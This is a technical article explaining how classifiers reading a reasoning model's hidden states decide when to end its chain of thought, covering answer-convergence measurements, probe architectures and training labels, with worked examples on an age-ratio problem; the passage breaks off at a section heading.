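# Hidden-state probes that decide when a language model should stop generating

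## How language models stop, and why they often go on too long

A stopping probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations as the model writes and estimates whether the model could stop now without harming its answer. Nearly all work on such probes dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of it concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps help, but every token takes time and money to generate, and on many questions a large part of the chain comes after the answer has stopped changing.

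### Three ways a text ends

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, appends it and repeats. No step in this procedure sets the length in advance. An ordinary chat model's text ends when the software picks a special end-of-sequence token, which is in the vocabulary and has its own probability at every step.

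Reasoning models have a second marker, the end-of-thinking token, which closes the thinking segment (the reasoning trace). *ESTAR* (2026) describes the output as the thinking segment, then this token, then the conclusion, all sampled from the same model in one run. The end-of-sequence token comes after the conclusion and closes the response.

Generation can also end because the software cuts the text at a maximum length set by the operator. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, set caps between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens for four open-weight models, and at most 7.7% of traces reached the cap in any of their 15 pairings of model and benchmark. Traces that do reach a cap tend to fail. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026)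 reports 96.5% correct answers among traces that produced an end-of-thinking token and 11.5% among those that reached a 10,000-token limit. Difficulty alone does not seem to explain which traces run over, since a problem's number in the exam, a rough measure of difficulty, explained less than 19% of the variance in which traces finished.

The end-of-thinking token is only one of the many tokens a model can generate at each step. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, found that it is often among the ten most likely tokens after a sentence ends, but ranks behind "wait", "or" or "but". If, for example, it had a 5% chance of being generated at each paragraph end, the trace would take twenty paragraph ends on average to close, whether or not the model had already settled on an answer.

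Ordinary training does little to tie the closing token to the state of the answer. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, write out the loss for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. Let *c* be the probability of the end-of-thinking token at some position. If the example continues there with another token *z*, the loss is

−log(1 − *c*) − log *q*(*z*),

where *q*(*z*) is the probability of *z* given that the reasoning goes on. The first term pushes *c* down and the second teaches which token comes next. Only at the single place where the example closes its reasoning does the loss become −log *c*, which pushes *c* up. So the model learns to stop where the example stopped, along with the particular wording that led there, and no term depends on whether the answer had already settled. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning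 Models* (2026), describes the result as a failure to terminate: models go on checking and backtracking after a correct answer, in some experiments even after an instruction to answer directly.

### Hidden states, probes and their scores

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the token's vector from the layer below, mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and outputs a new vector, called the token's hidden state at that layer, which is usually a few thousand numbers long. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get one number per vocabulary entry, then turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

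To build a probe, researchers leave the model's weights alone, collect hidden states from many traces, attach a label to each, and train a classifier to predict the label. The label may record whether the answer at that point is correct, or whether it matches the answer the model eventually gives. The simplest classifier is linear:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* holds one weight for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a single number. The sigmoid function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, reading one layer's state at the last token of each sentence.

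AUROC is one of two measures that recur in evaluations of probes. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, the probe ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, missing only 0.6 against 0.7, and the AUROC is 0.75.

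AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Dividing all four scores by ten leaves it at 0.75, although the scores no longer make sense as probabilities. A calibrated score can be read as a probability, so if a probe gives 0.8 to 100 cases, about 80 of them should be positive. If only 55 are, the probe is overconfident by 25 percentage points at that score. Expected calibration error averages these gaps over the whole range of scores.

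A probe can still separate correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well on a new dataset even when its calibration there is poor. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer is correct. For an 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, a probe trained and tested on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.03. On AIME, the same probe's AUROC dropped modestly to 0.76, but its calibration error was 0.28. A threshold set on one kind of question may therefore correspond to a different probability of being correct on another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode the correctness of their answers but do not use this information efficiently during generation. A stopping probe is meant to exploit that information.

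### One question, cut at seven points

Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, a school problem: Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, so how old will Allen be in ten years? Allen is 99 now, so the answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens.

To find out what it would have answered earlier, they took the question and the first part of the trace, closed the reasoning themselves with the end-of-thinking token, added the words "Final answer:", and let the model continue by always taking the likeliest token. The result is a forced answer. The operation works on a copy, so the original trace is unaffected. (Several papers, this one included, call the operation a "probe", the word that elsewhere means the classifier.)

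| Reasoning tokens before the cut | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model had the right answer by 512 tokens and spent the second half of the trace confirming it. Stopping at that point would have roughly halved the trace's length. Stopping at 256 tokens would have returned 112, which makes it a premature stop, one that gives a wrong answer where full reasoning gives the right one. Stopping as soon as the answer repeated would also have failed, because the first two forced answers are both Allen's present age, the right number for a step the model had not yet finished.

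### When answers settle

Liu and Wang applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. They split each trace into sentences and, after each sentence, appended the end-of-thinking token to force an answer from the text so far. Their answer convergence ratio is the position of the earliest sentence after which the answer no longer changes, divided by the total number of sentences. A trace of ten sentences whose answer is fixed from the seventh on has a ratio of 0.7. Measured in tokens, the ratio for Allen's trace would be between 0.36 and 0.48, because the answer settled between the cuts at 384 and 512.

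They ran the procedure on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On NaturalQuestions, which asks for facts, the distribution of the ratio peaks near 0, so most of the reasoning changes nothing. The distribution peaks around 0.8 on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and MATH-500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH), and near 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and the 2024 AIME.

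These peaks seem to conflict with a better-known figure. In the abstract of their June 2025 version, Liu and Wang write that on mathematics models typically converge after 60% of the steps, and Dong and colleagues repeat the figure. Both results can be right if "typically" refers to a mean or median, which includes the traces that settled early and can lie well below the peak when the distribution has a long tail toward zero. The 60% figure also describes models in general, while the distribution comes from one model. The distribution is the firmer result, and the 60% figure no longer appears in the abstract of the version that Liu and Wang published at the EMNLP conference that November.

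Even the distribution depends on how one cuts the traces. Brown and colleagues, using the much smaller Qwen3-4B, found that 87.8% of its MATH-500 traces contained an early correct answer that persisted at every later check. In those traces, the answer first appeared at a median of 21% of the length, far from the 0.8 that Liu and Wang found on the same benchmark. Part of the gap comes from trace length. Qwen3-4B wrote about 4,200 tokens per problem, while Liu and Wang's model wrote fewer than 2,000 under the same length cap, so a fifth of a Qwen3-4B trace can contain as much reasoning as two fifths of a trace from the other model. Brown and colleagues also left out traces that settled on a wrong answer, and they checked at no more than 40 places per trace, whereas Liu and Wang checked after every sentence.

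The number of checks matters because a single stray forced answer late in the trace moves the point of convergence to after it. Datta and colleagues, who also cut after every sentence, found about three strays per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions, each a brief switch to another answer and back. When they accepted a new answer only after it had held for several sentences in a row, the share of Qwen3-8B's reasoning that came after the last change rose from 46% to 60% on numeric questions. Cutting after every sentence therefore probably makes answers appear to settle later than they do.

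Not every late change can be dismissed as noise, though. In one of Brown and colleagues' traces, the forced answer reaches the correct 107 at 1,235 tokens, changes to 106, and returns to 107 for good at 1,573. At 1,235 tokens, an observer could not tell from the answer alone that it was about to change. All of these measurements use the finished trace, which a stopping rule does not have.

Other definitions of waste give figures of the same order. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, count everything after the model first reaches its final answer, and get 41–52% of reasoning tokens across five models. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sampled 16 forced answers at each cut and found the point where the share of correct answers first reached its maximum. Across six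 models and four groups of benchmarks, 64.3% of reasoning tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 percentage points below the maximum. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so part of this gap likely comes from choosing the best cut afterwards, and no real stopping rule should be expected to recover all of it. The gap was 17 points on GPQA-Diamond and under 2 on MATH-500.

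Guan and colleagues also compared repeated traces of the same question by the same model, and found that the wasted share differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two traces. Any limit chosen from the question alone will therefore be too long for some runs and too short for others, which is the reason to decide when to stop during generation.

### Two things called early exit

Papers on stopping often call it "early exit", a term with an older meaning. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses it for skipping layers within a single token. If the next word is already clear at a middle layer, the model predicts it from the hidden state there and skips the remaining layers. In one test, on an eight-layer model that summarized news articles, an idealized rule that exited at the first layer whose prediction matched the full model's used 1.53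 layers per token, with almost no loss in summary quality.

Layer skipping reduces the computation per token and is meant to leave the text unchanged, while stopping generation early produces fewer tokens with the same computation for each. The two are easy to confuse because one of the exit rules that Schuster and colleagues tested is also a linear classifier on a hidden state. Their classifier estimates whether the next token is already decided, while a stopping probe estimates whether the reasoning can end.

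### The stopping loop

A stopping probe works at decision points, positions in the trace such as the end of a paragraph or the word "wait". At each one the software goes through the same steps:

1. Read the hidden state *h* of the latest token at a chosen layer.
2. Compute the score *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*).
3. Compare *p* with a threshold τ.
4. If *p* is above τ, close the reasoning with the end-of-thinking token and take a forced answer. Otherwise let the model write on to the next decision point.

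Reading and scoring *h* take almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed *h* to produce its next token. A forced answer uses extra tokens, four or five at each cut in Allen's trace, but the loop needs only one forced answer, when it stops. If those seven cuts are the decision points, a good probe must output a *p* below τ at every cut up to 384 tokens and above τ at 512.

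## Where the probe reads and how it is built

The designer of a stopping loop has to choose where in the trace to run the classifier, which hidden states to give it, and what kind of classifier to use. These choices depend on each other. A classifier that works at the end of a calculation may fail in the middle of a sentence, which probably explains part of the disagreement over whether a linear probe is enough.

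### Decision points

Zhang and colleagues put their decision points where the model had just produced an answer. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained one of seven phrases that tend to introduce a new attempt, such as "wait", "double-check" or "another way". They then used a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to look for an answer in each chunk, and merged chunks without one into the nearest chunk that had one. The decision point is the last token of each merged chunk.

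Every score then refers to a definite answer, but the points are far apart. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, a chunk averaged about 330 tokens on GSM8K, 615 on MATH and 1,650 on AIME. The procedure also needs a second model, and Zhang and colleagues tested their stopping rule on finished traces. A live system would need some other way to notice that an answer has just appeared.

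Matching words in the text takes much less computation. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided traces at blank lines and used the sections that contained "wait" or "but". The trace for one competition problem in their paper had 48 such steps, and the correct answer first appeared at step 38.

*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) lets the model stop only at the words "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". In one example, the model had to work out how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. It wrote "Hmm" before doing any work, the probe gave 0.84, and generation continued. After working out the answer, 3, it wrote "Wait". The probe gave almost 1.00 and the software stopped the trace, for a total of 258 tokens instead of 1,105. These words work well as stopping points because the model tends to write them just as it starts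 to check itself. But if a model reaches its answer and continues without writing any of them, the rule cannot stop it.

At the other extreme, *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to stop at every token. In Allen's trace that would mean 1,060 decisions instead of seven. Deciding this often lets it react quickly. On MATH-500, in the 93% of traces where the answer first arrived within the first 70% of the text, the median stop came 6 or 7 tokens after the answer. Six tokens is the minimum, because the rule requires a majority among the last ten predictions. It needs some such vote because any of the thousands of decisions in a trace could be a false alarm.

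Akgül and colleagues tested three models, all of which write cue words, and acknowledge that models without them may need other triggers. Even a model that writes cue words may not do so on every kind of task. Nagle and colleagues found that "alternatively" was missing from 4.1% of their MATH traces but from 45.8% of their coding traces. The word was also more frequent after the answer than before it in 80.4% of the MATH traces, against 19.2% of the coding traces, and a cue that comes before the answer doesn't help in stopping after it. These figures cover only one of the three cue words, and "wait" may fill some of the gaps.

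A cue-based rule fails safely on a trace without cues, because it never triggers and the model reasons for as long as it would have without the rule. Sentence ends, which Liu and Wang used for their stopping classifier, are an obvious fallback because they occur in almost any text. A probe trained at "wait" would probably have to be retrained for sentence ends, since the hidden state there may be quite different.

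### Which hidden states the classifier gets

Zhang and colleagues used the final-layer hidden state of the chunk's last token. This vector can carry information about the whole trace, but the model also predicts the next token from it, so much of its content may have little to do with the state of the solution.

Wu and colleagues found that states vary a lot from one token to the next, and so averaged them. For a step of *n* tokens they computed

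*h̄* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ

from the final-layer states and then reduced *h̄* to 256 numbers by principal component analysis. This method finds the directions along which the training vectors vary most and keeps each vector's coordinates along the top 256. A linear probe then has 257 parameters to learn instead of several thousand, which helps when there are only 500 training questions, as there were here. The risk is that the method ignores the labels, so it can throw away a direction that varies little but separates the classes well.

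For a linear probe, averaging the states first is the same as averaging the tokens' individual sums:

*w*·*h̄* + *b* = (1/*n*) Σ (*w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*).

So the average can cancel noise, but it gives every token in the step the same say, including the many that carry nothing useful.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used one to follow a model's eventual answer through its trace. In its simplest form, such a probe has a learned vector *q* and gives token *i* the weight

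*a*ᵢ = e^(*q*·*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*q*·*h*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all tokens so far. The classifier then gets the weighted average Σ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. If *q*·*h* is 3 for one token and 0 for two others, the first gets 91% of the weight. If *q* is zero, all weights are equal and the result is the plain average. The software can keep running totals of e^(*q*·*h*ᵢ)*h*ᵢ and e^(*q*·*h*ᵢ), so it doesn't have to store the earlier states. Boppana and colleagues trained on randomly cut traces so that the probe would work at any length.

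Most of these probes read the final layer, perhaps partly because its states are easy to get. For example, lmdeploy, the software Wu and colleagues used to run their models, has built-in support for saving them. Akgül and colleagues concatenated the states of two middle layers and the final layer, which triples the size of the probe's input. They did this because earlier research suggested that different layers hold different kinds of information.

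Boppana and colleagues trained a separate attention probe on every layer. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the best layer was 32 of 61 for DeepSeek-R1 and 17 of 36 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. In DeepSeek-R1, probe accuracy rose sharply around layer 20 and stayed high through the last layers, so the final layer seems a reasonable default even if it isn't the best. In two smaller models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, probes on many layers failed and the pattern was much less clear. Boppana and colleagues suspect that training was unstable. If so, a failed probe at some layer is weak evidence of what information that layer contains.

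### From four thousand parameters to 0.2 billion

Many current models with about 8 billion parameters have hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on one such state has 4,096 weights and a bias. The alternatives are much larger:

| Classifier | Used by | Parameters at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one state | Zhang and colleagues | 4,097 |
| Attention probe, yes/no output | Boppana and colleagues (with four outputs) | 8,193 |
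| Two-layer network, 16 hidden units | Zhang and colleagues | 65,569 |
| LSTM with a 256-number memory | Liu and Wang (size here illustrative) | about 4.5 million |
| One transformer block of Qwen3-8B | Nagle and colleagues | about 193 million |

The two-layer network computes

*p* = σ(*w*₂·ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit is a small linear probe of its own, and the output combines them, so the network can respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum captures. Akgül and colleagues used the same form on their three joined states, where each hidden unit needs 12,290 parameters.

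An LSTM is a network that passes a memory along a sequence. Liu and Wang fed it the final-layer state of each sentence in turn. At sentence *t* it updates its memory *c* and produces an output *z*:

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *g*ₜ
*z*ₜ = *o*ₜ ⊙ tanh(*c*ₜ)
*p*ₜ = σ(*w*·*z*ₜ + *b*)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vectors *f*, *i* and *o* hold values between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new content *g* to add and how much to output. The classifier computes all four vectors from the current state and its previous output. The memory lets it detect patterns over time, such as a state that has barely changed for ten sentences.

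Nagle and colleagues copied the model's final transformer block, added a small output layer and trained both. Like an attention probe, the block takes a weighted average over earlier tokens. However, it uses many sets of weights, computes new ones from each current token, and passes the result through a large feed-forward network.

Zhang, Wu, Akgül, Nagle and their colleagues all call their probes "lightweight", although the block has about 47,000 times as many parameters as a linear probe. Every probe in the table up to the LSTM is under 0.1% of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, and an LSTM that runs once per sentence adds almost no computation. The block is about 2.4% of the model's size, runs at every token, and keeps its own stored record of the trace. It lowered generation speed by 10.8% on Qwen3-8B and 7.5% on Qwen3-14B. These slowdowns are larger than the block's share of the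 arithmetic, so much of the lost speed probably comes from how the block is attached to the serving software, and better engineering could recover some of it.

For now, a probe with a 10.8% overhead has to remove at least 10.8% of the tokens before it saves any time. Nagle and colleagues still cut the average time per MATH-500 problem by more than half. But on the science questions of GPQA, their probe removed only about 14% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, which would save only about 4% of the time with the same overhead. I would therefore call the LSTM "lightweight", but not the block.

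### Is a linear probe enough?

For each of 24 pairings of model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes and probes with a hidden layer of 16 or 32 units, under many training settings. The probe they selected was linear in 15 of the pairings. They take this as a sign that the model encodes correctness linearly.

The selection rule favoured linear probes, though, because it took the smallest of the ten probes with the highest validation accuracy. Each search covered 216 settings, a third of them linear, so if the hidden layer made no difference, the top ten would include a linear probe about 98% of the time. This estimate is rough because similar settings give similar probes. Nearly all 24 searches should then have ended with a linear probe, but nine did not, so a small hidden layer probably helped in some of those nine. The searches support the claim that linear probes are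 good enough for this task, but not the stronger claim that they are the best.

In apparent contrast, Boppana and colleagues found that attention probes did much better than linear probes at predicting, from any point in the trace, which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would eventually choose on MMLU-Redux. The best attention probe was right 87.98% of the time and the best linear probe 31.85%, where chance is about 28%. They explain that the model does not keep its current choice in the state of every token. A linear probe therefore often reads a token that lacks this information, while an attention probe can use earlier tokens that contain it.

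I find this plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the linear probe used training settings tuned for the attention probe, and a separately tuned linear probe might have done better. These settings matter a great deal, since the attention probe itself scored 25.5% with a learning rate a hundred times smaller. Second, the paper concludes that the attention probe reads out information the model already has, rather than working out the answer itself, because an attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%. But random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new questions, so even a very powerful probe would score near chance. A better reason to believe the conclusion is that a weighted average followed by a linear layer is too simple to solve most exam questions.

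The two results differ in target and position. Zhang and colleagues predicted whether an answer was right, just after the model had stated it, while Boppana and colleagues predicted which answer would come, at any token. An experiment by Nagle and colleagues helps separate these differences because it combines a yes/no target (has the final answer arrived yet?) with a decision at every token. Classifiers that lacked the transformer block and used only the current token's state scored 10–17% lower in Macro-F1 (which weights both labels equally) than the full probe. The full probe reached about 91%, so the simpler ones still scored somewhere between 74% and 82%, far better than guessing.

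Reading at arbitrary tokens therefore makes a single-state probe less accurate, but it doesn't explain a fall to near chance. The rest of the drop probably comes from the probe's target or from the tuning. A model moves from deriving to checking once it has an answer, so many tokens may carry some sign of whether it has one. The letter of the chosen option matters mainly when the model is about to discuss or name that option.

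Wu and colleagues compared architectures on one set of steps with four different labels. Averaged over their three models, the AUROC on held-out questions was:

| What the probe predicts | Linear | Two-layer type | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at this step is correct | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Answer matches the final one | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Step attempts an answer | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
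| Step adds something new | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The transformer, which took in all the steps so far, had a clear advantage only on the last label. This makes sense, because judging whether a step is new requires comparing it with the earlier ones. For the two labels about the answer itself, the average gain was at most 0.02. Even that may be an overestimate, because Wu and colleagues chose the transformer's settings by its score on the same held-out questions.

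The amount of training data also matters. With 500 training questions, the two-layer probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 on the training set but did worse than the linear probe in 8 of 12 held-out comparisons, a typical sign of overfitting. Nagle and colleagues had roughly 80,000 usable traces for Qwen3-8B, enough to train a far larger probe. In their experiments, starting the block from the model's own weights instead of random ones improved Macro-F1 by only about 0.1%, so the block's benefit seems to come from access to earlier tokens rather than from the copied weights. If that is right, a much smaller attention probe might get most of the same benefit on this label with a tiny fraction of the compute.

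## The labels a stopping probe is trained on

A probe learns to predict its labels, so the labels determine what a high score means. Papers on stopping use at least six different labels, and the same hidden state can be positive under one and negative under another.

### Labels that compare answers

Let *a*ₜ be the forced answer at decision point *t*, *A* the answer after full reasoning, and *K* the right answer from an answer key. Four labels use only these:

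- The correctness label is 1 if *a*ₜ = *K*.
- The consistency label is 1 if *a*ₜ = *A*.
- The lasting-consistency label is 1 if the forced answer equals *A* at *t* and at every later decision point.
- The safe-to-stop label is 0 if *A* = *K* but *a*ₜ ≠ *K*, and 1 in all other cases.

Akgül and colleagues get correctness labels by checking the model's own answers. After the model finishes a trace, they cut the text just before each cue word and force a short answer. A rule-based parser puts the answer into a standard form and compares it with the answer key. The probe reads the hidden state at the cue word, so its label describes the answer the model would have given just before it wrote "wait".

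Zhang and colleagues use Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer in each chunk and check it against the answer key. This is simpler than forcing the model to answer, but the label describes an answer in the text, and the model may give a different one when the software stops it there. Nagle and colleagues, who also take their label from the text, report that this happens, though rarely.

To assign consistency labels, Wu and colleagues show Qwen 3 32B the forced answer and the full-reasoning answer as if they came from two students, and ask it whether the answers agree. *ESTAR* defines a safe stop the same way, although its classifier reads token probabilities instead of hidden states. In 71% of the MATH-500 traces that *ESTAR* examined, the answer halfway through already matched the final answer.

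A single match can happen by chance, so Liu and Wang use the label that requires the match to last, checking after every sentence. Neither kind of consistency label needs an answer key.

The safe-to-stop label comes from Dong and colleagues. It is 0 exactly where stopping would be premature. If full reasoning ends in a wrong answer, the label is 1 throughout the trace, because stopping early cannot lose a correct final answer. They train a hidden-state probe on this label, as well as a classifier that uses features of the forced answers, such as their probability and how often they repeat.

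The correctness, consistency and safe-to-stop labels can differ only on questions that the model gets wrong with full reasoning, because otherwise *A* and *K* are the same. In Dong and colleagues' tests, these were 3–8% of the questions on GSM8K and MATH-500 for the two Qwen3 models, but 18–41% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. The choice among the three labels therefore directly affects few training examples on easy mathematics and many on harder or broader material.

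### Labels that depend on the text

Nagle and colleagues label every token. If the model first finishes deriving *A* at token *m*, the first-arrival label is 0 before *m* and 1 from *m* on. To find *m*, they use a second reasoning model from the Qwen3 series, with 30 billion parameters, as a grader:

1. The grader extracts the final answer from the model's conclusion.
2. It searches the trace for the passage that first reaches this answer, and copies out the passage.
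3. It checks that the passage contains the answer. If not, it searches again with a list of the passages that failed. After a fixed number of failures, the software drops the trace.
4. The software locates the passage in the trace by approximate string matching and takes its last token as *m*.

They first tried string matching alone, which produced many false positives. If the final answer is 42, that number may appear dozens of times in intermediate calculations or abandoned attempts. In principle, the grader can distinguish a derivation from a coincidental match. But the check in step 3 tests only whether the passage contains the answer, so it would also accept a coincidental match.

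Nagle and colleagues argue that this label already allows for self-correction, because any change of answer comes before the final answer arrives. But a model can reach its final answer, leave it and later return to it. In the trace from Brown and colleagues described earlier, the forced answer went from 107 to 106 and back to 107. If the text derived 107 before the change to 106, the first-arrival label stays at 1 while the forced answer is 106, whereas the lasting-consistency label is 0 until the model returns to 107. A perfect probe would have stopped before the change, but a probe that missed that point could stop while the forced answer is 106.

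Wu and colleagues also tried to detect when the reasoning stops producing anything new. Qwen 3 32B judges whether each step attempts a final answer, and whether it adds information to the earlier steps. They train one probe on each judgement and combine the two scores:

stopping score = P(attempts an answer) × (1 − P(adds something new)).

If the model restates its answer and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.72. The corresponding novelty label is 1 for a step that attempts an answer and adds nothing new.

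The grader's instructions treat a wrong step like a redundant one, even if it contains a new idea, and the grader has to spot the mistake without an answer key. This could lead the probe to stop the model as soon as it first derives a wrong answer, when it might still correct itself.

### Three traces

The table applies all six labels to the question about Allen's age in ten years, whose right answer is 109. Only the first trace is real. In the first invented trace, the model finds 109, then mixes up Allen and Darrell and ends on 73, Darrell's age in ten years. In the second invented trace, it never adds the ten years and ends on 99.

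Each string of digits gives the labels at the cuts after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens. The number after the arrow is the cut with the first 1, where a perfect probe would stop. The first-arrival and novelty rows also depend on the text. For these rows, the model is assumed to derive 109 just before the cut at 512 in the real trace. In one invented trace, it derives 109 just before 256 and 73 just before 768, and in another it derives 99 just before 256. Later steps are assumed only to restate the current answer.

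| | Allen's trace (real) | Right answer abandoned (invented) | Settled error (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109, 109 | 99, 73, 109, 109, 109, 73, 73 | 112, 99, 99, 99, 99, 99, 99 |
| Correctness | 0000111 → 512 | 0011100 → 256 | 0000000 → never |
| Consistency | 0000111 → 512 | 0100011 → 128 | 0111111 → 128 |
| Lasting consistency | 0000111 → 512 | 0000011 → 768 | 0111111 → 128 |
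| First arrival | 0000111 → 512 | 0000011 → 768 | 0011111 → 256 |
| Novelty | 0000011 → 768 | 0001101 → 384 | 0001111 → 384 |
| Safe to stop | 0000111 → 512 | 1111111 → 0 | 1111111 → 0 |

On Allen's trace, five labels give the same stopping point. The novelty label gives a later one, because the step that derives 109 is new and the next restatement is the first step that counts as redundant.

When the model switches from the right answer, 109, to the wrong one, 73, a probe that predicted correctness perfectly would return 109 and do better than full reasoning. A perfect novelty probe would also return 109, because the model repeats that answer before switching. Probes trained on lasting consistency or first arrival would learn to wait for 73. The plain consistency label even marks 128 tokens as a good place to stop, because the answer there matched the final wrong answer by chance.

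On the settled error, a perfect correctness probe never stops generation, so the model writes the full trace (1,060 tokens if it is as long as Allen's) and still answers 99. The other labels all save tokens without reducing accuracy. The safe-to-stop label saves the most because it is already 1 before the model has written anything, even though the forced answer at that point is 112, not 99.

A perfect probe is easier to imagine for correctness labels, which depend only on the current answer and the key, than for consistency, first-arrival and safe-to-stop labels, which also depend on how the trace ends. The model has just derived 109 at 512 tokens in Allen's trace and at 256 tokens in the invented trace, where it later abandons that answer, so its hidden state may be nearly the same at both points. The correctness label is 1 at both, but the consistency label is 1 in Allen's trace and 0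 in the invented one. To get both consistency labels right, a probe would have to predict that the model is about to change its answer in the invented trace.

### Answer keys and settled errors

Correctness labels seem the natural choice if the goal is right answers, but they need an answer key, which benchmarks provide. In a live service, as Wu and colleagues note, the labels would have to come from something like user feedback, which is harder to get.

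A correctness probe also tends to be overconfident on questions the model cannot solve. One reason may be that the model gets more answers right on the questions used to train the probe. For Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, 77% of the intermediate answers on MATH were right, but only 35% on AIME. A probe that had learned only the MATH average would give every answer 0.77 and be overconfident by 42 percentage points on AIME. This difference in average correctness probably explains much of the 0.28 calibration error that their MATH-trained probe had on AIME.

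Wu and colleagues found the same problem on held-out questions from s1K, a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science problems. The correctness probe was poorly calibrated, while the consistency and novelty probes did well at the strictest settings. They attribute this to test problems the model could not solve, since correctness calibration assumes that every question can eventually be answered. That explanation is incomplete, because the calibration questions came from the same 1,000 problems and should have included a similar share of unsolvable ones. With only 50 test questions, chance may have contributed, but the correctness probe was also overconfident on three other benchmarks, so the problem seems real.

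Consistency labels avoid most of this because every trace has a final answer. At the end of a trace the label is 1 by definition, whether the question was easy or impossible. The share of positives can still vary between datasets, but it doesn't fall simply because the model gets more questions wrong.

The drawback is that a consistency probe learns to stop when the model has settled on a wrong answer. If the probe is calibrated, a score of 0.95 means that the current answer has a 95% chance of matching the final one, but both may be wrong. On the training question, stopping there doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model would have given the same wrong answer later. On a new question, however, the probe might stop at a similar-looking error that the model was about to correct.

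*ESTAR* uses a partial remedy when fine-tuning the language model to write its own stop signals. If a trace ends in a wrong answer, the researchers append a hint containing the right one and let the model continue. They then place stop signals in the corrected trace where the forced answer matches its new final answer. This adds positive examples that lead to right answers, but it again requires an answer key, and the model would not have written the corrected part by itself.

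The safe-to-stop label also requires an answer key, and a high score from a probe trained on it doesn't mean the answer is right. Such a probe can stop the model early on questions it would get wrong anyway, where a probe trained on the correctness label would let it continue to the end. Dong and colleagues trained the same forced-answer classifier on both labels, and set each threshold so that premature stops should affect at most 5% of questions. The safe-to-stop version saved more tokens in 11 of 15 pairings of model and benchmark, and fewer in three. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it saved 23.9% of tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 7.6% for the correctness version, but on MATH-500 it saved 14.9%, compared with 22.3%.

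The choice of label can matter even when the two labels rarely differ. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, full reasoning was wrong on only about 4% of questions, yet the classifier trained on safe-to-stop labels saved 45.7% and the one trained on correctness labels saved 36.0%. Savings on the wrongly answered questions account for only 2.2 points of this 9.7-point gap. The rest probably comes from a few training examples with conflicting labels. If a confident, stable answer is sometimes wrong, the correctness label lowers the classifier's score for all similar states, including those with right answers. Some of the gap may also be chance, since a classifier trained on another sample of questions could behave differently.

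If an answer key is available and the goal is to save tokens without losing correct answers, the safe-to-stop label seems the better default. But the supporting results come from a classifier that reads forced answers, and hidden states may contain more or less information about which questions are hopeless. Without a key, the consistency label is the obvious choice. Studies disagree on whether correctness or consistency labels transfer better to new datasets.

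### Unequal numbers of positives and negatives

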